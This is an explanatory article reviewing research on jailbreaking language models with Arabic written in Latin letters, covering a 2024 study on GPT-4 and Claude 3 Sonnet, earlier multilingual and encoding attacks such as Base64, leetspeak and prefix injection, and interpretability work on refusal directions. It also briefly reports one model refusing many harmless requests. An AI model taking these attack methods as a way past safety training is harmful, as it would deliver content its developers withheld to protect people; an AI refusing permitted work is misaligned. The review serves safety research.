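# Jailbreaking language models with Arabic transliteration and Arabizi

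## Arabic in Latin letters and earlier jailbreaks across languages

Jailbreaking means wording a request so that an AI language model gives an answer its developers trained it to withhold. In *Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi* (2024), Al Ghanim, Almohaimeed and three colleagues at the University of Central Florida reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet sometimes gave harmful answers to Arabic requests written in Latin letters, although both models refused nearly all the same requests in standard Arabic. Most attempts still failed. Even with the most successful spelling, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to about one request in eight.

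### How people write Arabic

Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) is the formal variety that Arabs learn at school and read in newspapers and official documents. In conversation they speak dialects, such as Egyptian, Lebanese or Moroccan Arabic, which differ from MSA and from one another in vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation. The Arabic script usually leaves out short vowels. For example, writers spell *qalam* ("pen") with only its three consonants, قلم, and readers supply the vowels.

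Arabizi, whose name blends the Arabic words for "Arabic" and "English", is informal Arabic in Latin letters. Writers choose the Latin letter that sounds closest, and often use digits for sounds that English lacks. Some digits resemble the letter they replace, such as 3, which looks like a mirror image of ع, a consonant made deep in the throat. Al Ghanim and colleagues also call this form chatspeak. They use "transliteration" to mean a letter-by-letter rendering of Arabic that marks the sounds English lacks with accented letters instead of digits. "Romanized Arabic" covers both forms.

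Here are two harmless words written in each form. The spellings follow the letter table that Al Ghanim and colleagues made for their experiment, and the last column applies their rule of replacing each digit with the nearest English letter.

| Meaning | Arabic script | Transliteration | Arabizi with digits | Arabizi without digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sweet | حلو | ḥlū | 7lw | hlw |
| morning | صباح | ṣbāḥ | 9ba7 | sbah |

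Transliteration serves mainly learners of Arabic, linguists, and developers whose software handles Arabic script badly. Native speakers use Arabizi, which developed on early mobile phones that did not properly support Arabic script.

People still write Arabizi even though phones now have Arabic keyboards. The best recent evidence on why is a survey of 189 Arabic speakers, conducted between June and August 2025 and reported in *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues, 2026). Among respondents who explained their views, the most common reasons for using it were faster typing, not having to switch keyboards when mixing languages, and the informality of texting. Some write Arabizi for relatives abroad or other people who cannot read the Arabic script. Others object to it, and 15 respondents feared a loss of Arabic proficiency or cultural identity.

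More respondents had cut back on Arabizi since they began texting than had increased their use. The decline was sharpest among Egyptians, ten of whom had stopped using it, while four Tunisians typed Arabic only in Arabizi. These numbers are small, and Keleg and colleagues, who recruited respondents through social media, personal contacts and researchers' mailing lists, do not present the sample as representative of any country. The results also don't show how much people use Arabizi with language models. Al Ghanim and colleagues expected Arabizi to be the more likely of the two romanized forms in chatbot conversations in Arab countries, but gave no usage figures.

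Arabizi has no official spelling. An earlier study that Keleg and colleagues cite found 69 spellings of the phrase "God willing" in one collection of Algerian comments. One spelling can also stand for different words, as with *matar*, which can mean either "airport" or "rain". Jayakumar, Halder and Dabre (2026) explain in *Scripts Through Time* that romanization in general can merge distinct words into one string and give a single word several forms, which makes it hard to convert the text back. Still, writers from the same country share habits. When Keleg and colleagues asked people to romanize common words from their own dialect, each word drew about four to seven different spellings on average, but one spelling often dominated. For example, 13 of 25 Egyptians wrote the word for "law" as *qanoon*.

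These habits affect how well the 2024 experiment represents ordinary typing. Al Ghanim and colleagues used one fixed table to convert harmful requests from MSA into Latin letters, whereas people usually write everyday Arabizi in dialect. Keleg and colleagues excluded sentences likely to be MSA from part of their study because, apart from exceptions such as prayers, romanized versions would seldom look natural. Of the about 170 papers on Arabizi that they identified, three dealt with romanized MSA.

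Arabizi writers also usually spell out short vowels, though not consistently, so "my love" can appear as *7abibi* or *7bibi*. But a table that works from Arabic script has no short vowels to convert, so it produces strings without them, such as *7lw*.

Even the digits vary by region. In the 2024 table, 9 stands for ṣād, the heavy *s* that begins the word for "morning". Keleg and colleagues matched spellings from five countries letter by letter, and none of them used 9 that way. Algerians, Moroccans and Tunisians used it for qāf, a *k*-like sound from further back in the mouth, so a Moroccan could mistake *9ba7* for a different word. The table uses 8 for qāf, which is common in Saudi Arabia, but some Egyptian, Lebanese and Tunisian respondents used 8 for *gh*.

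So the prompts resembled what people type, but were regular and somewhat artificial. It is hard to say which way this biases the results. Unfamiliar spelling might confuse a model that would have understood ordinary Arabizi, or it might avoid a refusal that ordinary Arabizi would have triggered.

### Safety training and two explanations of its failures

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, which is called pretraining. Developers then train it to follow instructions and, in safety training, to refuse harmful requests. In one common method, people judge the model's answers, a second model called the reward model learns to imitate those judgements, and developers adjust the language model so that its answers score better. Developers also employ people to attack the model before release, which is called red-teaming, and use the successful attacks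 to improve the safeguards.

This procedure trains a model to tend to refuse but does not guarantee that it will. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) described a jailbreak as an altered version of a prompt that the model would normally refuse, sent in the hope of an on-topic answer. They sorted responses into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases, which included responses from a model that had not understood the request. This third category matters a great deal for unusual spellings, because a model that misreads a harmful request and talks about something else has neither refused nor helped anyone do harm.

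Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first, which they called competing objectives, is that a model learns to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. In one of their attacks, the user told the model to begin its answer with a phrase of agreement. The model tends to follow this instruction because it looks harmless, and refusals rarely come after such an opening in its training text. Under this attack, GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 22% of 32 harmful prompts. The figure fell to 6% when a neutral greeting replaced the agreeing phrase, which suggests that much of the attack's success came from the wording of the opening.

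The second reason, mismatched generalization, is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand requests in forms it was never trained to refuse. The main example was Base64, a standard way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits. When Wei and colleagues encoded the requests and asked for encoded replies, GPT-4 answered 34% of the 32 prompts, against 3% for the same prompts in plain English. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, was safer on the encoded prompts largely because it could not understand them. It answered only 3%, and its responses to 91% were unclear.

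Applied to Arabizi, this second account implies that the model must have learned the form well enough to answer, but that its safety training must not have covered it. A model that has learned too little Arabizi will produce a confused response. The closest thing to Arabizi that Wei and colleagues tested was leetspeak, the English habit of swapping letters for similar-looking digits and symbols. It had little effect. GPT-4 answered 9% of the prompts, and Claude v1.3, an earlier Anthropic model, answered none.

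Both causes were proposed as hypotheses and largely remain so. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training of GPT-4 or Claude, and described their evidence as indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the pair as a prominent hypothesis about a poorly understood problem, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) bases its experiments on the second cause.

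### Arabic in two multilingual studies from 2023

If safety training reaches only some kinds of text, it may leave gaps in languages other than English. Two groups looked for such gaps in October 2023, and both included Arabic.

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a public test set, into twelve languages. They sent each version to GPT-4, translated the replies back into English and judged them by hand. An attack counted as successful only if the reply stayed on topic and either encouraged the harmful aim or offered at least one usable step towards it.

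The prompts succeeded 0.96% of the time in English, 53.08% in Zulu and 43.08% in Scots Gaelic. The rates were lower in Hmong (28.85%) and Guarani (15.96%), mainly because about two-thirds of the replies in each were unclear; GPT-4 often just named the language or translated the request. The paper's best-known figure, 79%, is the success rate for an attacker who tries all four non-English languages and needs only one to work.

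GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 3.65% of the prompts in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), or about 19 of 520, compared with five in English. It refused 93.85% of the MSA prompts.

For the main test in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had native speakers translate 315 harmful English prompts into nine languages instead of using machine translation. They tested the prompts on ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and GPT-4. They also used GPT-4 to judge the answers, after its verdicts in a smaller trial had agreed closely with those of human raters. The table gives the unsafe rate, the share of harmful prompts that received a harmful answer, for prompts with no added jailbreak text.

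| Study and model | Class given to Arabic | English | Arabic | Highest single language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and colleagues, GPT-4 | high-resource | 0.96% | 3.65% | 53.08% (Zulu) |
| Deng and colleagues, ChatGPT | medium-resource | 0.63% | 6.03% | 28.25% (Bengali) |
| Deng and colleagues, GPT-4 | medium-resource | 0.95% | 3.49% | 12.7% (Bengali) |

The rows differ in their prompts, translators and judges, so small differences between the studies mean little. In every row, Arabic was somewhat less safe than English and much safer than the worst case.

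Deng and colleagues concluded that harmful answers become more common as a language becomes scarcer online. On average, ChatGPT's unsafe rate rose from 4.34% in high-resource languages to 14.92% in low-resource ones, and GPT-4's rose from 3.60% to 10.16%. The pattern was less consistent for individual languages. ChatGPT had the same rate in Swahili, a low-resource language, as in Vietnamese, a high-resource one, and a higher rate in Thai than in either.

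The language of the request also made much less difference when the researchers added a well-known English jailbreak text to the prompts. ChatGPT's unsafe rate then reached 82.54% in Arabic and 72.06% in English, while GPT-4's was 29.84% in Arabic and 28.25% in English.

The two papers class Arabic differently because they measure different things. Yong and colleagues used a taxonomy based on how much raw and labelled data researchers have for a language, which put Arabic in the top group with English, Mandarin, Italian and Hindi. Deng and colleagues used a language's share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that developers use for pretraining. Arabic's share was between 0.1% and 1%, which made it medium-resource. The same difference in method moves Hindi from high to medium and Bengali from medium to low. Neither study called Arabic low-resource, and the very high attack success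 rates that Yong and colleagues reported come from languages with far less data.

Yong and colleagues interpreted their results as a case of mismatched generalization, though they acknowledged that they had shown how the attack works but not why. An experiment by Deng and colleagues provided some evidence for this interpretation. They had ChatGPT generate harmful and ordinary requests with suitable responses, translated them into the nine languages, and trained ChatGPT further on the resulting 500 pairs. Its average unsafe rate on plain non-English prompts fell from 10.19% to 3.95%. Versions trained on a larger share of safety examples were safer but scored lower on general tests of language understanding and common sense.

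Both studies tested Arabic only in its own script. The other multilingual jailbreak work that Al Ghanim and colleagues reviewed also kept to each language's standard written form. The resource classes rate Arabic as a whole, but a model could have plenty of safety training in MSA and hardly any in the spellings people use on their phones. Al Ghanim and colleagues tested the Latin-letter forms with the 520 AdvBench prompts on the same version of GPT-4 that both 2023 studies had used.

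## The 2024 experiment on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet

### Preparing and sending the prompts

The 520 AdvBench prompts are short English instructions that ask for things like threats, misinformation, discrimination, cybercrime, and dangerous or illegal advice. Al Ghanim and colleagues translated them into MSA with GPT-3.5 Turbo and proofread the translations. They then used their letter table to convert each Arabic prompt into transliteration, Arabizi with digits, and Arabizi without digits. For transliteration, they also consulted an online converter.

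For comparison, the researchers tested the prompts in English, leetspeak and Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). They also tested MSA with a version of prefix injection, an attack from Wei and colleagues that tells the model to begin its answer with an agreeing phrase. In their version, they put the phrase after the request but didn't tell the model to use it.

This made seven versions of each prompt. The researchers sent all of them to GPT-4-0613, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and to Claude 3 Sonnet, released in early 2024. The main results therefore come from 7,280 responses.

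The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero so that each model would give nearly the same answer every time. Commercial services do not guarantee such consistency. In *The Great Pretender* (2026), ten runs of each prompt at temperature zero matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both models are much newer than Claude 3 Sonnet, and differently worded answers can both be refusals. Al Ghanim and colleagues also plotted how much their rates changed between two runs at different settings.

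### Five outcomes, sorted by hand

Al Ghanim and colleagues read the responses themselves and sorted them into two kinds of refusal and three kinds of non-refusal. In a direct refusal, the model plainly declines. In an advice refusal, it warns that the request is illegal or harmful, or offers content with the opposite aim. For example, GPT-4 might respond to a request for an article promoting violence against a group by writing one about peace.

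Non-refusals fall into three categories: translation, misunderstanding and unsafe. A translation only puts the prompt into English or Arabic script. A misunderstanding is an unrelated answer, or one that shows the model did not fully understand the request. Only a clearly harmful answer counts as unsafe, and the study's attack success rate is the share of all 520 prompts that received one.

The researchers started with three categories (direct refusals, misunderstandings and unsafe answers) and added the other two when they kept finding responses that did not fit. They sorted the responses by hand because strange spellings produce odd answers that software can easily misjudge. For example, when asked about making a bomb, one model gave instructions for an Egyptian dessert called "the bomb". A program that only looked for refusals would have counted this as a successful attack.

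GPT-4 refused only 17% of the prompts in Arabizi with digits, the lowest refusal rate of any form, but it gave harmful answers to just 3.46%. A program that counted every non-refusal as harmful would have made the least harmful of the three romanized forms look like the most dangerous.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found the same problem when they tested translating requests into four low-resource languages as an attack on three small open models. They measured a 96.0% success rate when they searched the responses for refusal phrases, but only 2.7% when a language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. They read 50 responses from Vicuna, one of the three models, and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

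Using a language model as the judge would have introduced its own errors. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna, 2026) compared one automatic judge with human labels. The judge distinguished refusals from other responses with 87.5% to 95.0% accuracy in MSA, Egyptian, Levantine and error-filled Arabic, but only 77.5% in Arabizi.

Judging harm is difficult even in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). In *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS*, by Abed, Khan and colleagues (2026), trained raters assessed answers to 801 MSA prompts, and GPT-4o caught only about 22% of the answers they marked unsafe. *Jais 2* (2026), a paper by the developers of a family of Arabic models, reports the opposite error on a different test, where GPT-4o often labelled acceptable Arabic answers unsafe.

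### Main results

The table gives the percentage of the 520 prompts that fell into each category, so one prompt is about 0.19%. Three of the Claude rows add up to roughly 100.2%, which suggests that the researchers counted one response twice in each of those rows.

| Model | Form of the prompt | Unsafe | Misunderstanding | Translation | Advice refusal | Direct refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
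| GPT-4 | English | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 99.04 |
| GPT-4 | Leetspeak | 3.46 | 0.96 | 27.12 | 5.19 | 63.27 |
| GPT-4 | MSA | 2.50 | 2.31 | 0 | 3.08 | 92.12 |
| GPT-4 | MSA with prefix injection | 6.35 | 4.23 | 0 | 1.54 | 87.88 |
| GPT-4 | Arabizi with digits | 3.46 | 60.96 | 18.46 | 5.38 | 11.73 |
| GPT-4 | Arabizi without digits | 10.19 | 46.35 | 11.15 | 19.23 | 13.08 |
| GPT-4 | Transliteration | 12.12 | 28.65 | 23.46 | 22.50 | 13.27 |
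| Claude 3 Sonnet | English | 0 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.19 | 99.42 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Leetspeak | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.19 | 99.42 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | MSA | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.77 | 98.46 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | MSA with prefix injection | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.19 | 98.65 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Arabizi with digits | 1.92 | 52.12 | 1.35 | 10 | 34.81 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Arabizi without digits | 4.62 | 32.88 | 1.73 | 15.19 | 45.58 |
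| Claude 3 Sonnet | Transliteration | 2.88 | 7.12 | 0 | 10 | 80.19 |

GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 63 of the 520 prompts in transliteration, compared with 13 of the same prompts in MSA. Its refusal rate fell by about 59 percentage points, but its rate of harmful answers rose by less than ten points. When GPT-4 stopped refusing, it usually misread or translated the prompt instead of answering it.

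Removing the digits from Arabizi raised the number of prompts that GPT-4 answered harmfully from 18 to 53. Refusals of both kinds also rose, from 17% to 32%, while misunderstandings fell by about 15 points. These figures fit Al Ghanim and colleagues' observation that both models understood Arabizi better without digits. When GPT-4 could not read a prompt, it was unlikely to give an attacker a useful answer, but it also had less reason to refuse.

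Claude was safer than GPT-4 in every form. It gave the most harmful answers, 24, in Arabizi without digits, and gave 15 in transliteration, the form that worked best against GPT-4. Claude refused about 90% of the transliterated prompts, but it sometimes cited copyright as the reason, so it may not have recognized the harm in every prompt it refused.

These rates are for each spelling separately, but an attacker could try all three. Against GPT-4, that would give a combined success rate between 12% and about 26%. The rate would be 12% if the same prompts succeeded in every spelling, and 26% (134 out of 520) if no prompt succeeded in more than one.

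Al Ghanim and colleagues also ran AdvBench on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an open model that Meta intended for English. It misunderstood 52.88% of the MSA prompts but still gave harmful answers to 35 MSA prompts (6.73%), more than twice as many as GPT-4. In English, it gave harmful answers to 0.38% of the prompts. The researchers did not report results for romanized Arabic because they had found that the model could not understand most Arabic.

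### Setting aside the misread prompts

The 12.12% rate depends on both how often GPT-4 understood a transliterated prompt and how often it gave a harmful answer when it did. The following recalculation, which does not appear in the 2024 paper, uses the published percentages to roughly separate the two.

GPT-4 translated 122 of the transliterated prompts and misunderstood 149. Of the remaining 249 responses, 63 (25.3%) were harmful. It translated none of the MSA prompts and misunderstood 12. Of the remaining 508 responses, 13 (2.6%) were harmful. The same calculation gives 24.0% for Arabizi without digits and 16.8% for Arabizi with digits. Claude's highest rate on this measure is 7.1%, for Arabizi without digits.

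GPT-4's responses determined which prompts stayed in the calculation. The 249 transliterated prompts that remained may have had shorter sentences, more familiar words or different subjects than the 271 that dropped out. So the result does not mean that GPT-4 would have answered a quarter of all the prompts if it had read transliteration perfectly.

But this selection cannot explain the gap between the two forms. GPT-4 gave only 13 harmful answers in MSA altogether. Even if all 13 came from the 249 prompts that remained in transliteration, the MSA rate for those prompts would be 5.2%, about a fifth of the transliteration rate.

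Leaving out the translations is also debatable, because a model that translates a harmful request correctly has understood it and not refused, although it has given no harmful help either. With translations included, the transliteration rate is 17.0%. Some refusals may have come from a model that recognized one alarming word and missed the rest, which would make the rate among properly understood prompts higher than calculated.

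### Where the paper's wording goes beyond its results

In Al Ghanim and colleagues' table, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 13 plain MSA prompts, and to 33 when an agreeing phrase followed the request. The counts for Claude were one and three. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that "using Arabic in its original form to prompt LLMs is safe", and its abstract's statement that MSA is insufficient to produce unsafe content even with prefix injection.

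The 33 harmful answers also exceed the 18 that GPT-4 gave in Arabizi with digits. Prefix injection, an older English technique, therefore worked better on GPT-4 in standard Arabic than one of the three new spellings. The order was different for Claude, which gave ten harmful answers in Arabizi with digits. When Al Ghanim and colleagues discuss prefix injection, they compare it only with transliteration and Arabizi without digits, which both produced more harmful answers. They also tried prefix injection by hand in the two companies' chat interfaces, on Arabic requests that the models had already refused, and the models kept refusing. Those trials may have led to the stronger wording, but the test on all 520 prompts is better evidence.

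The MSA baseline looks sound. Yong and colleagues had counted 19 harmful answers in their MSA test, not far from the 13 in this experiment. They had also tried prefix injection in English, which succeeded 13 times, well below the 33 successes in Arabic in this experiment. However, the two groups used different raters and may have worded the attack differently, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the phrase worked better in Arabic.

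Al Ghanim and colleagues also suggest that unconventional spelling may be a weakness in other languages, because harmful answers rose in leetspeak too. GPT-4 gave 18 harmful answers in leetspeak, up from two in English, but Claude's increase from none to one is too small to count as evidence.

### How far the figures can be trusted

The jump from 13 to 63 harmful answers is too large to be explained by a few borderline labels. Smaller differences are less certain. Arabizi with digits produced only five more harmful answers from GPT-4 than MSA did, and slightly stricter labeling might have reversed the order.

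Al Ghanim and colleagues state that two annotators agreed on the five categories, but they do not report how often two people working separately put the same response in the same category. Zbib and colleagues measured this on 300 Arabic responses, using only refusal and non-refusal, which leaves less room for disagreement than five categories. Their annotators agreed 89.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement.

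Some responses also fit none of the 2024 scheme's five categories. Of 44 responses that did not effectively refuse harmful prompts, Zbib and colleagues judged 25 harmful, six confused and four safe redirections. The other nine mixed a refusal with some of the requested content. An annotator using the 2024 scheme would have to label such a response either a refusal or unsafe.

Many of AdvBench's prompts resemble one another. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that 24 of the 520 ask for bomb-making instructions. If one spelling of a word gets past a model's training, it may do so in many of these prompts. The 520 results are therefore less informative than results from 520 unrelated requests would be.

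The study used mechanically romanized MSA rather than everyday dialect, which limits what it can show about ordinary users. Al Ghanim and colleagues proofread the MSA translations but do not report asking Arabic speakers whether the romanized versions looked natural. Zbib and colleagues had annotators check 30 prompts that the researchers had converted into Arabizi for their own tests. The annotators rated 22 natural or mostly natural, six understandable but unnatural, and two invalid or changed in meaning.

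The unsafe rates also don't measure how much the harmful answers would have helped anyone. Souly and colleagues proposed a score for this, which gives a refusal zero and any other answer the average of two ratings from 0 to 1, one for how specific it is and one for how convincing. When they tried to reproduce the Scots Gaelic attack of Yong and colleagues, they found GPT-4's answers generally vacuous or incoherent. In two experiments, they found that jailbreaks that get past safety training also tend to make a model less capable.

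The same may have happened with romanized Arabic. Among the examples that Al Ghanim and colleagues print, one answer to a request about hurting people lists broad kinds of abuse and neglect, then urges readers to recognize and report them. Others come closer to practical criminal advice. Without a score for each answer, it is impossible to tell which type made up most of the 63.

In another respect, the rates may be too low, because each figure in the main table comes from a single attempt per prompt and a real attacker can ask again. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 2 in plain English, 100 times each, at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. Half of the requests got at least one harmful answer by their stricter measure, though the model's output also included incoherent and unrelated text.

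These questions are now hard to settle by repeating the original test. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page gives July 21, 2025 as the retirement date of Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for both GPT-4-0613 and the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that produced the translations. Researchers can send the same prompts to current models, but they cannot copy every setting, because the newest version of Anthropic's programming interface no longer accepts a temperature. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to make the models publicly available again at some point.

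## Evidence on why romanized Arabic got through

Al Ghanim and colleagues could not inspect the internals of GPT-4 or Claude 3 Sonnet, so they looked for causes in the replies. Certain odd replies recurred, and the prompts that produced them tended to share the same few words.

### The copyright and Google replies

In response to 60 of the 520 transliterated prompts, Claude said it could not reproduce copyrighted material, although the requests had nothing to do with copyright. This tended to happen when a verb such as "write" or "create" came with a noun such as "article", "song" or "program". It happened with harmless requests too. Claude wrote a blog post encouraging friendship and love when the researchers asked in English or Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), but when they asked in transliteration, it cited copyright and offered to summarize the article instead.

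In Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), GPT-4 sometimes called itself a Google AI assistant while refusing a request, although OpenAI built it. Al Ghanim and colleagues found 24 prompts that led to this kind of refusal, including ones about false information and fake news.

The researchers suspected shortcut learning, in which a model links particular words to a stock response instead of relying on the meaning of the whole sentence. If a refusal depends on a few familiar words, a spelling that disguises them could prevent the refusal while leaving the rest of the request readable. They also guessed that a filter checked Claude's prompts for copyright violations before the model answered. They pointed out that some replies followed the copyright statement with advice about the harmful topic, so Claude had understood those requests.

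They didn't test either idea inside the models, and the friendship example may have a simpler explanation. Claude's offer to summarize "the article" suggests that it misread a request to write a new text as a request to copy an existing one. That misreading would produce a copyright refusal even without a filter.

Small wording changes raised the unsafe rate from 1.67% to 14.17% for the copyright group, and from 0% to 5.06% for a comparison group of other transliterated prompts. The difference fits the word-association hypothesis, but the groups were not well matched. The copyright prompts mostly asked Claude to write or create something, and such requests may be easier to turn into a harmful answer whatever words they contain. Before the changes, Claude had also refused every prompt in the comparison group, but it had misunderstood nine of the 60 copyright prompts and answered one harmfully.

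The unsafe rate for the Google group rose from 0 to 18.75%, but 18.75% of 24 prompts is 4.5 prompts. Similarly, the copyright figure of 14.17% works out to 8.5 of 60 prompts. Averaging two runs or two annotators' labels would produce halves, but the paper mentions no averaging here. Either way, each rate depends on fewer than ten harmful answers.

### Too little data or too little adversarial training

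Yong and colleagues had blamed GPT-4's mostly English training data and the lack of attention to low-resource languages in its safety training. Al Ghanim and colleagues accepted that this explanation might hold for romanized Arabic, but thought it highly unlikely for MSA. They suggested that the main cause was too little adversarial training across languages, in which developers expose a model to attacks and teach it to refuse them.

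Their objection is weaker than it appears, because GPT-4 refused about 95% of the plain MSA prompts. Most of the failures that need explaining were in the romanized forms, where they conceded that scarce data might be the cause. The two accounts also overlap, since in both the failures come from gaps in what developers taught the model to refuse, but they differ in emphasis. If scarce data is the main cause, models should become safer as a language becomes more common in their training text. If adversarial training matters more, models from different developers could behave very differently in the same language.

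The data account combines two possible shortages, one in pretraining and one in safety training. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried to separate them in *The Language Barrier*. Safety training in high-resource languages improved their models' behaviour, but the same training in lower-resource languages helped very little, so they attributed the problem to pretraining. Deng and colleagues had reduced ChatGPT's unsafe rate considerably with only 500 multilingual examples, but that result was averaged over nine languages, several of which have plenty of text.

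Two large studies from 2026 test how far scarcity explains the failures. *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) tested ten models in English and 78 low-resource languages. It counted only requests that a model had handled safely in English, so that failures in both languages would not inflate the result. Translating these requests produced unsafe answers in 21.9% to 44.4% of cases on average, depending on the model. The worst results clustered in certain language families, and this pattern was broadly similar across models.

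A shared pattern would be expected if the models lacked data for the same languages. But translation also tended to break down for those languages, so the ranking of languages may partly reflect garbled prompts. Differences in how the models handled each language remained after every control, which suggests that developers' choices matter too. The study had no high-resource language other than English, so it cannot show whether the risk shrinks steadily as data grows. Migone works for Welo Data, which sells multilingual training data, and in a company statement blamed gaps in multilingual safety data and evaluation (Welo Data, 2026).

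Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, covered fewer languages but included Arabic, in its own script. They used the 315 prompts of Deng and colleagues in ten languages, and collected ten answers to each from 61 model configurations. A configuration is a model at one setting for randomness, so the 61 represent only 16 models. To separate the possible causes of a failure, the researchers fitted this equation to about 1.9 million responses:

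P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability. θ is the model's general safety, and δ adjusts it for the language. β is the difficulty of the prompt in English, γ is the overall difficulty of the language, and τ is any extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. The factor α measures how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

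Some results support the data account. Prompts with a large τ were most common in the two languages with the least data, Javanese (44%) and Swahili (34%). They made up between 17% and 27% of prompts in each of the other seven languages, including Arabic. GPT models also often failed most in Swahili or Javanese.

However, 22 of the 61 configurations were less safe in English than in low-resource languages. These were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of responses were unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The reversal matters less for DeepSeek, whose overall unsafe rate was only about 3%. Incomprehension explains little of Grok's reversal, since only 2.2% of its responses showed it and correcting for them changed the unsafe rate by less than one percentage point.

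Under both accounts, English should be the safest language if developers do most of their adversarial training in it, so neither easily explains this result. Zhang and colleagues found the reversal again in 22 of 53 configurations on a second set of prompts, but they do not know what causes it.

Other recent results also show that a language's resource level does not determine how safe a model is in it. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports attack success rates in Arabic from zero for two models to 17.2% for Olmo-32B. One of the two models at zero, gpt-oss, also refused many harmless requests. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), Qwen2.5-14B complied with 24.7% of harmful prompts in Belarusian but 92.0% in Tajik, although the paper treats both languages as low-resource.

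The amount of web text in a language seems to affect how a model represents its own role. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) measured the internal pattern associated with behaving as an assistant in Qwen3-32B. The larger a language's share of web text, the more closely this pattern resembled the English one. Similarity between a language's vocabulary and that of English made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for that share. The study did not measure refusals.

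These studies vary the language, whereas Arabizi varies how people write one language. In an example of the second kind from *BanglaShield* (2026), six models all flagged a harmful request as unsafe in Bangla script, but five classified it as safe when it mixed Bangla with another language. This is only one request, and the models were classifying it rather than answering it. For romanized Arabic, the most relevant test of internal causes comes from a benchmark that includes both romanization and ordinary translation.

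### Minionese and the internal signal of harm

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, July 2026) paired each of 385 harmful prompts from AdvBench with a harmless prompt of the same structure. It prepared the pairs in 18 languages, with four versions in each: ordinary translation, a mix of the language with English, the translation converted to another script, and a version translated back and forth to make the wording less natural. The resulting 55,440 prompts were tested on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Cohere's multilingual Aya Expanse.

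Attacks in romanized Arabic succeeded against Aya 84% of the time. Success rates were even higher for other languages that normally use non-Latin scripts. For Korean, the rate against Aya rose from 14% in ordinary translation to 98% in Latin letters, and for Hindi, the rate against Llama rose from 15% to 99%.

To explain this, the researchers looked at activations, the numbers that each layer of a model computes as it processes text. A refusal direction is the difference between the average activations for prompts that a model refuses and the average for prompts that it answers. Earlier experiments in English had found that removing this direction from the activations suppresses refusals, and that adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests.

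Wang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* that a refusal direction computed from English also works in many other languages. Yet Llama 3.1 complied with 82.9% of their harmful prompts in Yoruba. A model can therefore have a working refusal mechanism that some harmful prompts do not trigger.

Ifebi and colleagues treat refusal as a threshold, so the model refuses if the prompt's activations point strongly enough in the refusal direction. A harmful prompt can then get through if the activations represent the harm in a form that barely points in that direction, or if they don't represent the harm at all. They attribute the success of romanization to the second failure, and describe the internal signal of harm as collapsing before it reaches the refusal mechanism.

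They measured the signal by training simple classifiers to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using only the activations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the classifiers scored at least 0.85 in all but the lowest-resource group of languages. Arabic was in the second-highest group. They also measured the angle between the patterns that marked harm in each language and the English ones, where 0° means full alignment and 90° means none. The angles were 40° to 65° even in the highest-resource languages and reached 85° to 90° in the lowest.

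But the main figures for these measurements use ordinary translation, so they show that the three models could register harm in Arabic script, not that romanization destroyed the signal. The evidence is also correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. They did not replace activations to check whether the model's behaviour changes, a more direct test that they left for future work.

Other studies disagree about where the failure occurs. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues that models represent the harm internally but do not act on it. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), prompts in low-resource languages were only weakly connected to the internal patterns for safety in English. That evidence is correlational too.

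The 84% figure needs even more caution, because Ifebi and colleagues counted a response as a success whenever an automated judge did not classify it as a refusal. They filtered out incoherent responses, but checked only for language, valid characters and length, so a fluent answer to the wrong question or a translation of the prompt would pass. Counting this way in the 2024 experiment would have raised GPT-4's rate for Arabizi with digits from 3.46% to about 83%.

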